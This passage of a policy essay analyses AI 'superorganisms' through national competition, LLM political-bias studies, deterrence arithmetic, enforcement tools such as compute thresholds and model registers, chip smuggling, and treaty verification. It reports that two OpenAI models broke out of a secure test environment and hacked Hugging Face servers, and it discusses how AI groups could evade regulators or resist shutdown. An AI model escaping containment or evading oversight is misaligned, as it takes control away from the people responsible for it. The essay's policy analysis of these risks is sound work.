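Dai answered that the country could survive but would fall behind in resources and bargaining power until its opinions had little effect on how the universe turned out. Shah objected that this prospect could influence governments only if they thought through the long-term effects of AI, considered this argument and were confident enough to act on it. Natural selection works without such foresight because whatever does worse leaves fewer descendants, and Shah saw no similar feedback between countries.

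Dai conceded that he had oversimplified, and now described the contest for the universe as the last stage. Before that, leaders and voters would want power and prestige for their own sake, some authoritarian governments would centralise their economies anyway, and some countries would go to war. He thought a forecast could ignore countries that resisted centralisation and fell far behind, because they would hardly influence the future.

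Shah is right that falling behind doesn't automatically change a government's rules. But a country's values can gain influence as its share of resources grows, even if no other government changes anything. If B's economy doubled every eight weeks and A's every ten, B would control 94 per cent of their combined output after three years. At familiar growth rates, its share would stay close to half for decades.

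How much this matters to people in A depends on why they wanted the ban. If they didn't want to live among superorganisms, they still have what they wanted. If they thought creating and deleting minds was cruel, they have failed, because most of it now happens in B.

### The appeal of Soviet planning

Dai's example of imitation is the Soviet Union. When its planned economy looked for a while like it might outperform Western ones, many people in the West supported a switch to central planning. Many intellectuals had already supported it because they thought it was better in theory. Dai expected the same pressure to copy a country that handed its economy to a single AGI and did well, and he thought the threat of war would make the pressure stronger.

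The example is also evidence against Dai's argument. The Soviet Union was a military rival for decades, yet the large Western economies kept their markets. Dai, who was also using theory to predict the future, called the episode a cautionary tale about doing so.

People imitate what seems to work at the time, so a bad system can spread before its faults become clear, and countries can abandon it afterwards. Countries can also copy a method without adopting the values behind it. Someone in the 1950s could want Soviet growth rates without wanting one-party rule. Similarly, A's government might allow superorganisms for the income while most of its citizens still considered them cruel.

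### What Chinese and American models say about politics

Language models are the best current example of an export that might carry values. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically important people in up to six languages, without mentioning opinions. In a new conversation, they then gave each model its own description and asked how the writer seemed to feel about the person. American models working in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models working in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Both the language and the model's region of origin affected the results.

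Questions about everyday morality gave a different result in *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which compared the answers of ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys with those of thousands of people in both countries. One survey asks about moral priorities such as loyalty and equality, and the other asks whether actions such as divorce can ever be justified. On both surveys, every model analysed answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the second, the lean towards American answers was only about a tenth smaller in the Chinese models than in the American ones. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

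The survey of moral priorities doesn't distinguish well between Americans and Chinese people. Even the average of the Chinese people's answers was slightly closer to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. But every model's answers leaned further towards the Americans' than that average did.

Chinese models seem to differ from American ones mainly on subjects that matter to the Chinese government. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When the questions were in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer 10 to 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models less than 3 per cent. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work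 on nuclear weapons. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. The Chinese model that refused least was released before China's 2023 chatbot rules took effect, which suggests that the rules cause much of the censorship, though Pan and Xu note that their study can't prove this.

Models from other countries sometimes support the Chinese government too. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), a model from the French company Mistral did so on two topics, compared with four for DeepSeek. However, every model except DeepSeek agreed that China does not respect minority rights.

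A model's country of origin is an even poorer guide to how it answers questions about Russia. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* describes an Estonian test of 60 models. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba was among the best at resisting Russian propaganda, while models from the French company Mistral were in the bottom third. Anthropic's models ranked first, but an Anthropic model also graded the answers.

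### How much of the bias reaches foreign users

When a Chinese model is used abroad, its answers in English and other foreign languages matter more than its answers in Chinese. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) put 1,200 questions to the model. Its bias was strongest in the simplified Chinese used on the mainland, weaker in the traditional Chinese used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and nearly absent in English.

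A test of newer models in October 2026 supports the same conclusion. *How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026) found that Chinese models took China's side more often in Chinese than in English, and generally less often when told that a US company was using them. Using them as agents also seemed to reduce the bias. Most recent Chinese models rarely refused a question, but they often endorsed official positions. Some openly criticised the government. When asked whether China violates human rights, GLM-5.3 Flash answered "Yes" and listed the main areas.

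In September 2025, the US government's CAISI reported that in its tests, DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The American models' rates were 2 to 3 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, which also gives the rates for one DeepSeek model. CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later with a larger set of questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, used a harsher test. It presented five Chinese models with ten false claims from Chinese state-linked media and counted how often they repeated a claim or dodged the question, according to The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models*.

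| Test | Models | In English | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | 5% | 12% |
| CAISI, December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 7% | 26% |
| NewsGuard, July 2025 | Five Chinese models | 60% | 67% |

The rates depend so much on the choice of questions that no single figure describes how biased Chinese models are. The testers also have their own interests. Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026) reports that Chinese models gave balanced answers on only 17 to 41 per cent of 967 sensitive topics, but the German company Aleph Alpha, which ran the test, builds competing models. CAISI's test measures agreement only with the Chinese government's narratives, not the American government's, so it can't show which country's models are closer to their own government. The American commerce secretary used the DeepSeek report to argue that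 relying on foreign AI is dangerous.

CAISI has since published evaluations of two more capable Chinese models without any political results. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro for ability and cost, and its joint assessment with Britain of Kimi K3 covered only hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

### China's influence on American models

China also influences American models without exporting anything. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a large public collection of training text for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in more than 3.1 million documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. The matching documents made up 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part, but 3 to 24 per cent of the documents in it that mentioned particular political leaders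 or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matches were on known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread beyond them.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by further training Llama 2, an older Meta model originally trained on little Chinese text. After it was trained on 6,400 state-scripted articles, almost 80 per cent of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect, so the language alone doesn't explain the result.

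Waight and colleagues couldn't retrain commercial models, so they asked the models the same questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China 88 per cent of the time for Claude Opus and 84 per cent for GPT-4o, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. They then compared 37 countries whose main language few outsiders speak. When they asked in the local language, the models tended to answer more favourably about governments that allow less press freedom. They don't consider any one of these studies decisive, but they think state control of the media best explains all of them together.

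American models sometimes apply foreign censorship as well. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes how Meta's independent Oversight Board tested ten models from five American companies and DeepSeek. Working from Australia, the researchers asked the models for political criticism of governments and leaders. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about five countries that restrict political speech and 14 per cent of those about five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none, so developers can avoid the problem.

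To have this kind of influence, a country needs control over what people write in its language, or laws that make foreign developers cautious. It doesn't need to lead in AI, and this weakens the link Shulman drew between a country's strength and the spread of its values.

### Selling models and giving them away

The American government wants to lead partly through exports. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) describes a policy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), the United States and its allies restrict China's access to the most advanced chips and the machines that make them. The article also reports that in September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling American models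 on a large scale. Distillation might transfer American values as well as skills, because a model trained on another's answers may pick up its opinions. This could be one reason Chinese models answer moral questions as Americans do.

Chinese companies have gained users abroad by giving models away. People had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 3 billion times by August 2026, according to CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find*. On OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models, the share of Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to more than 45 per cent in June 2026. Uber Eats has built its search on Qwen, and Airbnb's chief executive has said that the company's customer service relies heavily on Qwen.

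China also promotes its approach to regulating AI. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, list three international plans that China has proposed since 2023, in which it promises developing countries "inclusiveness". The United States remains wary of international forums. Wong and Fedasiuk fear that other governments will adopt Chinese standards, which would help Chinese companies and raise costs for American ones. They concede that China's diplomacy may so far have been more show than substance. But a government that copied China's rules on what models may output would adopt the Chinese government's values even if all its citizens used American models.

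American officials are considering restrictions on Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), by a former State Department official, criticizes the government for being slow even to publish its tests. CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unused for months.

A company that gives a model away also gives up control over it. In Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors*, the American company Nous Research says it retrained a Qwen model with about 53 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text. The share of answers that contained propaganda fell from 22 to 1 per cent, and the company called the cost "insignificant" next to the original training. CBS News reports that an Israeli company, which was about to publish its own retrained version of Qwen, found a fall from 89.8 to 2.8 per cent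 on another test. Both companies tested their own work, but the results suggest that an open-weight model's political values are easy to replace.

Customers can't retrain a closed model in this way, and its supplier can withdraw it. In June 2026, The Decoder noted that Claude Fable 5 was unavailable outside the United States. A country that sells access to closed models may therefore gain more bargaining power than one that gives its models away.

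### Whether models change their users' values

All these tests measure what models write, not what readers believe afterwards. Waight and colleagues cite research showing that models can persuade people, but they did not test this themselves. They also repeated their comparison with 952 questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real users had asked in ChatGPT conversations and on Chinese websites. The answers in Chinese were again more favourable, so people who ask such questions probably receive biased answers.

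Most uses of a model don't involve politics. Someone who orders dinner through a search engine based on Qwen won't find out how the model describes Taiwan. But political claims can appear in ordinary work. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, added official Chinese wording implying that Taiwan is part of China, even though the task didn't require it.

Users may reject a model's values when they notice them. After Boox, a maker of e-readers, switched its assistant to a Chinese model, the assistant blocked the words "Winnie the Pooh", a nickname for Xi Jinping, and denied the persecution of the Uyghurs. Customers complained, and Boox went back to an OpenAI model. Users are much less likely to notice an omission than a refusal like this, so exported models could plausibly change what people know about a few sensitive subjects. The studies give much less reason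 to expect these models to change how people think a country should be run.

### A war that kills 90 per cent of the winners

Force is the most direct way to spread values, and in an age of nuclear weapons, fear of retaliation is the main deterrent. In Shulman's example, one power is made up of self-concerned individuals and the other of superorganisms. A first strike by either would destroy the other completely, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's inhabitants.

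Suppose a self-concerned person values her present life at 1 and her life after a victory at V. A first strike gives her one chance in ten of surviving, so it is worth V/10 to her. She would support it only if victory made her life more than ten times as good.

A superorganism's members care about the group's aims, and the group can restore the dead from saved copies as it builds new computers. To grow back from a tenth of its former size, it has to double about 3.3 times (log₂ 10). If its economy doubles every eight weeks, this takes about six months, and afterwards the group also holds the other power's territory. If its economy doubles every 25 years, regrowth takes 83 years. So the example depends on both very fast growth and a willingness to die.

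Deadlier weapons would do less to deter a superorganism than one might expect. If it doubled every eight weeks and retaliation destroyed 99.9 per cent of it, it would need about ten doublings to recover, or roughly a year and a half. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something it couldn't rebuild. Saved copies are small and easy to hide in many places, but chip factories and power stations are neither. A superorganism that lost all its chip factories could not keep doubling at that rate.

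Shulman expects the victor to build new hardware from "the spoils of war", but a strike that completely destroys a country would leave few working factories to capture. His example also leaves out other powers. If a third power, as large as the victor was before the war, stayed out of the fighting, it would end up about ten times as large as the victor, and would remain so if both grew equally fast. Unless the spoils made up the difference, a superorganism that wanted power would have lost its position in the world by fighting, even though it won.

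The attacker in the example also knows exactly how bad the retaliation will be. In a real war, it would have to consider the chance of losing everything. If it held half of the world's resources and only wanted more, it might accept up to a 50 per cent risk of total destruction for the chance to double its share. If it mainly wanted to protect what it had, it would accept far less risk.

### Who would decide to attack

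A country that allowed superorganisms would probably still have human citizens, whereas Shulman's attacker contains only superorganisms, and nobody could restore the humans from saved copies. If the human citizens, or leaders who answered to them, controlled the weapons, the threat of retaliation would deter an attack much as it does today. Deterrence would fail only if superorganisms, or a ruler who cared little about the population, controlled the weapons.

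Superorganisms could make such a ruler more dangerous. Shulman points out that a state could fill its army, civil service and police with copies of one saved mind and keep replacing them before their loyalties drifted. These copies would obey even an order to carry out a suicidal attack, which human officers might refuse.

However, a group isn't aggressive just because its members accept deletion for a cause. If their shared aim were to keep the country's human citizens alive, they would do all they could to avoid this war.

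A country that others believe to be undeterred may get its way without fighting. If B demanded that A drop its ban and A's government believed that B would rather fight than give way, A might give in. But rivals who expected this would have good reason to form an alliance, or even to attack before B's superorganisms were ready.

Shulman also mentions that a country with a large enough economic or technological lead might disarm the others. This wouldn't require anyone to accept mass death, so it could tempt human rulers too. The country would have to be able to destroy or block nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons, because even a few warheads could destroy the attacker's cities.

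### People, rulers and AI systems

A country's people, rulers and AI systems may have different values, though Shulman writes of a nation spreading "its values". In the surveys that Haslett and colleagues used, Chinese people put great weight on loyalty and considered the death penalty highly justifiable, while Chinese models answered more like Americans. A foreign company that adopts Qwen may therefore import the Chinese government's position on Taiwan without the Chinese public's moral outlook.

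American exports have a similar mismatch. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study in which 96.3 per cent of models landed in the libertarian-left quarter of a popular political test. If that holds for American models, a Republican administration that promotes them abroad is spreading views that many of its supporters reject. Buyl and colleagues also found clear differences among American models on progressive values, so the views that spread depend partly on which company's models customers choose.

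When a country gains resources, this benefits the values of whoever controls them. In his exchange with Dai, Shah worried most about a government that uses AI to gain power until its people can no longer control it, perhaps because its propaganda is good enough to win every election. Such a government would impose its values on its own citizens before anyone else.

The AI systems' values might also drift away from everyone's. Shulman expects owners of emulations to try changes that raise output but might alter what the emulations care about. Where competition is fierce, an owner who refuses could go out of business. Over time, this could produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. He suggests choosing and testing the first emulations carefully, so that the superorganisms that grow out of them keep more of what people value. If that failed, a government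 that had dropped its ban to protect its way of life might lose that way of life even if it won the race.

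## Enforcing a restriction at home and at the border

A government that bans superorganisms has to define them in terms a court can apply. A regulator then has to find the groups that fit the definition, prove that they fit it, and stop them. But the owners of these groups may be able to move the work to a country with no ban.

### What the law would have to define

Shulman defines a superorganism by its members' motives, which is hard to write into law because groups with different motives can behave the same way. Suppose two companies each run 1,000 copies of one accountant and delete them every evening. In the first company, the copies accept deletion because they care about the group. In the second, they accept it because they signed contracts for a short life, as Hanson proposed. The two companies' accounts and deletion records look the same, but only the first company runs a superorganism.

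Limiting the number of copies is a poor way to restrict superorganisms. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents on the equations of fluid motion, and any company that sells access to a chatbot runs many copies of one model at once for unrelated customers. A limit of 1,000 copies would forbid both but allow a superorganism with 900 members.

Most existing bans avoid this problem because they describe what a system does to people. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and indiscriminately collecting facial images to build databases. An inspector can look for a camera that rates employees' moods, but a superorganism may do nothing unusual to anyone outside it.

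Lawmakers could instead ban something easier to observe, such as an owner deleting an emulation within a year of creating it. A regulator could check this from computer records without asking what anyone believed. But a ban that broad would also rule out Hanson's contracts, so a rule that is easy to check may reduce a country's output far more than one that covers only what lawmakers object to.

A definition based on motives would lead to false accusations. Suppose 10,000 companies each run a large group of copies, and ten of these groups are superorganisms. A test of motives correctly flags nine of the ten, but also flags 5 per cent of the innocent groups. The regulator then has about 510 suspects, of which fewer than 2 per cent are guilty.

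### What a regulator could observe

A regulator could draw on several kinds of evidence, none of which would be enough alone.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Compute bought or rented | How many copies a company could run | What the copies do |
| Data centres | Where large groups could be running | Which customer is doing what |
| Registered AI agents | Who answers for each agent | Agents that nobody registered |
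| Company records | When copies started and stopped, and what their training rewarded | Anything the company left out |
| Audits | How copies behave in tests | How they behave the rest of the time |
| Whistleblowers | Plans and hidden operations | Anything that only loyal members know |

A large superorganism would find it hard to hide its use of compute, especially while growing. If it used 1 per cent of a country's computers and doubled every eight weeks, it would need all of them within about a year unless the country built more. It would have to stay small to avoid notice, and if it did grow at that rate, the regulator would have less than a year to act.

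Whistleblowers would probably be less useful for regulating a superorganism than they are now. The EU has set up confidential tools for reporting breaches of the AI Act, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. People use such tools because their aims sometimes differ from their employer's. The members of a superorganism share its aims, so those who know most about it would not want to report it. The regulator would depend on the people around the superorganism, such as engineers and accountants.

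In one respect, a superorganism would be easier to investigate than a human conspiracy, because an inspector with access to one saved copy could test its loyalties, as Shulman expects owners to do, and learn something about every member. The results might be better evidence of motive than courts usually get about people. But copies of current AI models behave differently in teams than alone, so the inspector might have to test a whole group. Deleting the test copies afterwards would also repeat the practice the government wanted to stop.

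### Why compute thresholds weaken

Governments have used training compute to decide how closely to watch a model. Joe Biden's order on AI required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a set compute threshold. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and two colleagues proposed a national register of advanced models, with a threshold just beyond GPT-4, the largest model then available. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) explains that they expected the threshold to move, and that they chose it to mark the limit of what the government knew, not to estimate where danger begins.

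A fixed threshold loses its value as algorithms improve, because developers need less compute to reach the same ability. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a model that takes *C* today will take

*C* / *r*^*t*

after *t* years. Suppose *r* is 3 and the government sets its threshold at exactly the compute that a dangerous ability requires. Two years later, developers can reach that ability with a ninth of the threshold. The government can keep lowering the threshold, but it will then have to watch many more developers, most of whom are building nothing dangerous.

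Training compute is also the wrong quantity to limit in a ban on superorganisms. A developer trains a model once, using the same amount of compute whether it then runs ten copies or ten million. An emulation comes from a brain scan, so it may need no training run at all. A limit on the compute a company uses to run its copies would fit better, but it too would weaken as software improves. If each copy needs half as much compute, the same computers can run twice as many.

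### Registering models and agents

Under Hadfield's proposal, developers would register their models with the government and tell it in confidence how much compute and data they used, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They wouldn't have to pass any test. Businesses that buy a model's services would have to check its registration, much as employers check that a new employee may legally work in the country. If the government suspended the registration, these businesses would have to stop using the model, so Hadfield describes registration as an "off-switch". Hadfield also proposes a register of AI agents, which could link each one to a person or company that others can sue.

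The United States has no such register for AI, though China has registers for algorithms and chatbots. The proposal's main advantage is that thousands of buyers would do much of the checking, and foreign developers would have to register to sell to them. But a superorganism that works only for its owner has no buyers to check its registration. Hadfield leaves open whether a business should have to check registration when it downloads an open-weight model for its own use. If a register showed that one company had 10,000 agents built on one model, the regulator would know to investigate that company but would still have to determine whether the agents formed a superorganism.

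### The EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a useful test of how much a regulator can do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit responsible for the most powerful models had 36 people. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The whole office has about 145 staff, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises it. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that supervision will probably require more than 150 people, and that the EU's rigid pay scales make it hard to compete with AI companies for staff.

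METR's assessment of Anthropic took a little more than half a year of one person's work. At that rate, 36 people working only on assessments could assess almost 70 companies a year. They would need more than seven years to assess the 510 suspects in the earlier example. They could assess the handful of companies that build the leading models, but not everyone who runs many copies of such a model.

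The office has strong legal powers for its size. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale, demand documents, fine a company for misleading answers, and order a recall when it has a serious and well-founded suspicion of a large-scale danger. Its first formal requests, in August 2026, also covered outside evaluations and how developers monitor models after release, according to Mondaq. The recipients included developers of some of the world's most advanced models.

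If the EU banned superorganisms and divided enforcement as it does under the AI Act, the AI Office would share the work with national authorities. The office supervises general-purpose models and the systems that their own developers build on them, while national authorities supervise most other systems. The AI Office would therefore investigate a superorganism that OpenAI ran on its own model, but a national authority would investigate one that a bank ran on the same model. Some member states have been slow even to appoint their authorities.

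Fines alone might not deter a company, but the threat of closure would be a much stronger deterrent. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover for banned practices. If a company has a one in four chance of being caught, the expected fine is less than 2 per cent of turnover, and the gains from a workforce that multiplied output severalfold would easily exceed that.

Shutting down a superorganism may be difficult even when its owner cooperates. In July 2026, as Stan describes, two of OpenAI's models broke out of a secure test environment and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A regulator therefore can't assume that owners always know what their systems are doing or where. A government that regarded emulations as people would also have to store them or pay to keep them running, since it could hardly delete them all.

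### If the police are superorganisms too

Shulman's remark that enforcement might require emulation police, perhaps even superorganisms, makes more sense given how fast emulations could think. An emulation that thought 1,000 times as fast as a person would experience 8,000 hours, or about eleven months, during a human inspector's eight-hour day. It could plan and commit an offence while the inspector was still reading the morning's reports.

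Emulated police officers could keep up with the groups they watched, but the government might have to repeatedly replace them with fresh copies to stop them sympathising with those groups. If the officers accepted deletion for the sake of the force, they would themselves be a superorganism.

Human police would have one advantage over software because they could pause it. The law could require data centres to keep records and stop a group's computers on request, and inspectors could then examine the copies at their own pace. Pauses would be expensive in a fast economy. If competitors doubled in size every eight weeks, a group that stopped for two weeks would be about 16 per cent smaller than them. A government could also use ordinary AI to search the records and leave the decisions to people. So the difficulty Shulman raises is real, but it doesn't prove that only a superorganism can police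 superorganisms.

If the state exempted its own police, the damage would depend on the reason for the ban. A government that wanted to protect human jobs could run some police copies without defeating its purpose. But one that considered mass deletion cruel would itself be carrying it out every day, and one that feared concentrated power would be concentrating it further. Shulman imagines perhaps one officer for each of the other residents and points out that such a force could uphold a liberal democratic constitution or keep a totalitarian government in power permanently.

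Much would therefore depend on who chose the mind to copy. A parliament could require the police force to copy several people with different political views, and give courts control over the saved originals. The exemption would still be hard to keep narrow, because the army and the tax office could ask for copied staff too. The government would also have the skills to drop its ban quickly if a rival pulled ahead. This might make it more willing to keep the ban for now, but foreign governments would have reason to wonder whether it was using the copies only for policing.

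### Moving abroad and renting computers there

A ban that worked perfectly at home would still leave room for regulatory arbitrage. A company can send a model or a saved emulation abroad in hours. The country would keep its existing data centres for a while, because the company can't move a power station, but new data centres might be built elsewhere. The company might not need to move its offices, because its staff could direct a superorganism running on rented computers in another country.

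American limits on chip exports to China have run into the same problem. Grunewald (2026) explains in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in other countries as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. In November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the limits, issued a rule intended to stop people from using foreign data centres to get around them (BIS, 2026).

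The rule took effect on 19 November. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. The rule applies worldwide, counts linked data centres together, and can cover chips already in place if the data centre later takes on such a customer. Suppliers should keep records of how each data centre checks its customers. If a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead.

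This is probably the most ambitious attempt yet to control computing across borders, and it is too new to judge. The American rule depends on who the customer is, but a country enforcing a ban on superorganisms abroad would have to find out what the customer's computers are doing. The United States can also impose conditions on foreign data centres because they want chips based on American technology, and most countries have nothing comparable to withhold.

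### How many chips get through

Smugglers have moved many chips to China, even though chips should be easier to control than software because they are physical objects that one company designs and a few companies build into servers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 H100s (90 per cent range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total.

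Epoch AI started with public allegations that add up to almost 300,000 H100s. It allowed for false reports and for chips that never reached China, and assumed that investigators and journalists discover about a quarter of the trade. It based this share on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. This method gave a median of 530,000. A second method, based on the number of sellers in China and how much each sells, gave a median of 700,000. The two methods support each other to some extent, though they share some of the same evidence.

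These figures leave out computers that Chinese companies rent abroad. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China use more than 1.5 gigawatts of electricity.

Prosecutors can prove much less than this. Diario TI's *Estados Unidos investiga un presunto desvío de servidores a China* warns against mixing up court cases, trade records and statistical estimates. In a case announced in March 2026, American prosecutors said that an intermediary had bought about $2.5 billion of servers, and alleged that at least $510 million of them went to China over a few weeks in 2025. The defendants have not been convicted. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) blames continued smuggling on weak enforcement and poor coordination between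 jurisdictions. Her organisation, C4ADS, used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments worth only about $13.4 million.

Governments could learn more about smuggling by comparing their trade records. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Investigators could start with this gap, though it doesn't prove smuggling.

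### Nvidia before the Senate

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had not knowingly sold to smugglers. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him as saying the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer". A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

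The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, was also concerned about Chinese developers remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied that the customers of companies that rent out computing power were not his customers, and called knowing the end users "a real problem". Nvidia has developed software that helps identify and locate its chips, but Huang acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Two bipartisan bills would tighten the controls further.

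Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 chips by November 2025, but when Nvidia checked at the American government's request, it found about 86,000. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified substantially all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Nvidia stopped selling to the company after some inspections of its shipments were blocked, and the Justice Department is still investigating. If the manufacturer and the government together need more than a year to locate 50,000 chips, a regulator would find it much harder to locate copies of a file.

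The export controls may still have done a lot to slow China down, since American companies have several times as much compute. Such controls can preserve a lead even if some chips are smuggled. A ban on superorganisms might need to be enforced more tightly because, unlike smuggled chips, a hidden superorganism could grow by using its earnings to buy more computers.

### Models that nobody can recall

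American officials now rely more on controlling hardware. The November rule removed an earlier export control on the trained parameters of AI models, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Such a control could achieve little for open-weight models anyway. A regulator can order a developer to stop distributing an open-weight model, but people who have already downloaded it can keep running it. The AI Office's power to recall a model is therefore much more effective against a company that keeps the model on its own servers. Users can also retrain an open-weight model, so they might be able to remove any built-in limits meant to stop copies from working together.

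A leaked emulation would also be impossible to recall, and it would be a copy of a particular person, whom strangers could run and delete as often as they liked.

Someone who downloaded a model or emulation would need a great deal of hardware to run the thousands of copies that make up a superorganism, so a regulator who couldn't control the file could still watch the data centres. That would work for as long as a large group needed a large building. If each copy came to need a hundredth as much computing power, a group that once filled a data centre might fit in an ordinary office.

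## Agreements between rival states and how they could be checked

Two rival governments may each be willing to restrict AI only if the other does. They can agree that each will keep its restriction as long as the other does, and may respond if the other cheats. Cheating then brings an advantage only until the other side notices and catches up.

In the two-country game, with the original figures, a country gains 10 by dropping its rules alone but loses 40 if its rival drops them too. If country A breaks an agreement and country B discovers this in time with probability p, A can expect

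10(1 − p) − 40p.

A's expected gain from cheating is negative once p, the chance of discovery, is above 20 per cent, so B's inspectors could miss most violations and still deter A. If A fears B enough to value the lead at 150 instead of 100, cheating while B complies gains A 25, and the chance of discovery has to be above about 38 per cent to deter it.

### How quickly the other side has to notice

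Discovering the cheating helps B only if it can still respond. Suppose a lead of K months would be decisive, meaning that the country ahead could impose its will on the other. If the two start level, the agreement is safe as long as

v(D + R) < K,

where D is the number of months B takes to discover the cheating, R is the number it then takes to respond, and v is how many months of progress, at today's pace, A gains on B in each month of cheating.

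Suppose a 12-month lead would be decisive, and B takes six months to discover that A is cheating and three more to respond. If B stands still while A develops AI at today's pace (v = 1), A is nine months ahead when B responds, and B can still recover. But if AI speeds up its own development so that A moves twice as fast (v = 2), A is 18 months ahead by then and has won. To respond in time, B would have to discover the cheating within three months.

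An existing lead changes the result. The United States is about seven months ahead of China, so it would need only five more months of progress to gain a decisive lead, while China would need 19. At today's pace, a total delay of nine months would be short enough to protect the United States but not China. China therefore has good reason to demand quicker inspections, or to refuse a deal until it has caught up. Fist, Khan and colleagues argue in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that the United States should extend its lead, partly to strengthen its position in negotiations. A longer lead would strengthen that position, but it would also leave China more exposed to American cheating.

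Governments can rely less on verification if they agree to narrower limits. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Dario Amodei thinks a global agreement needs either strong verification or limits so narrow that cheating wouldn't bring an existential military advantage. A promise to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions is narrow enough, because a country that broke it would gain little advantage over its rival.

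A ban on superorganisms is at the other extreme. An economy of superorganisms that doubled every eight weeks would grow almost thirtyfold in nine months. B would probably notice such growth early, but that economy would double again for every eight weeks B took to respond.

B can respond faster if it keeps chips and trained staff ready, though the same preparations would help it cheat and might alarm A. Inspectors can also save time by not waiting for proof. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation, and that nuclear non-proliferation already uses a similar presumption.

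### A treaty between the leading powers

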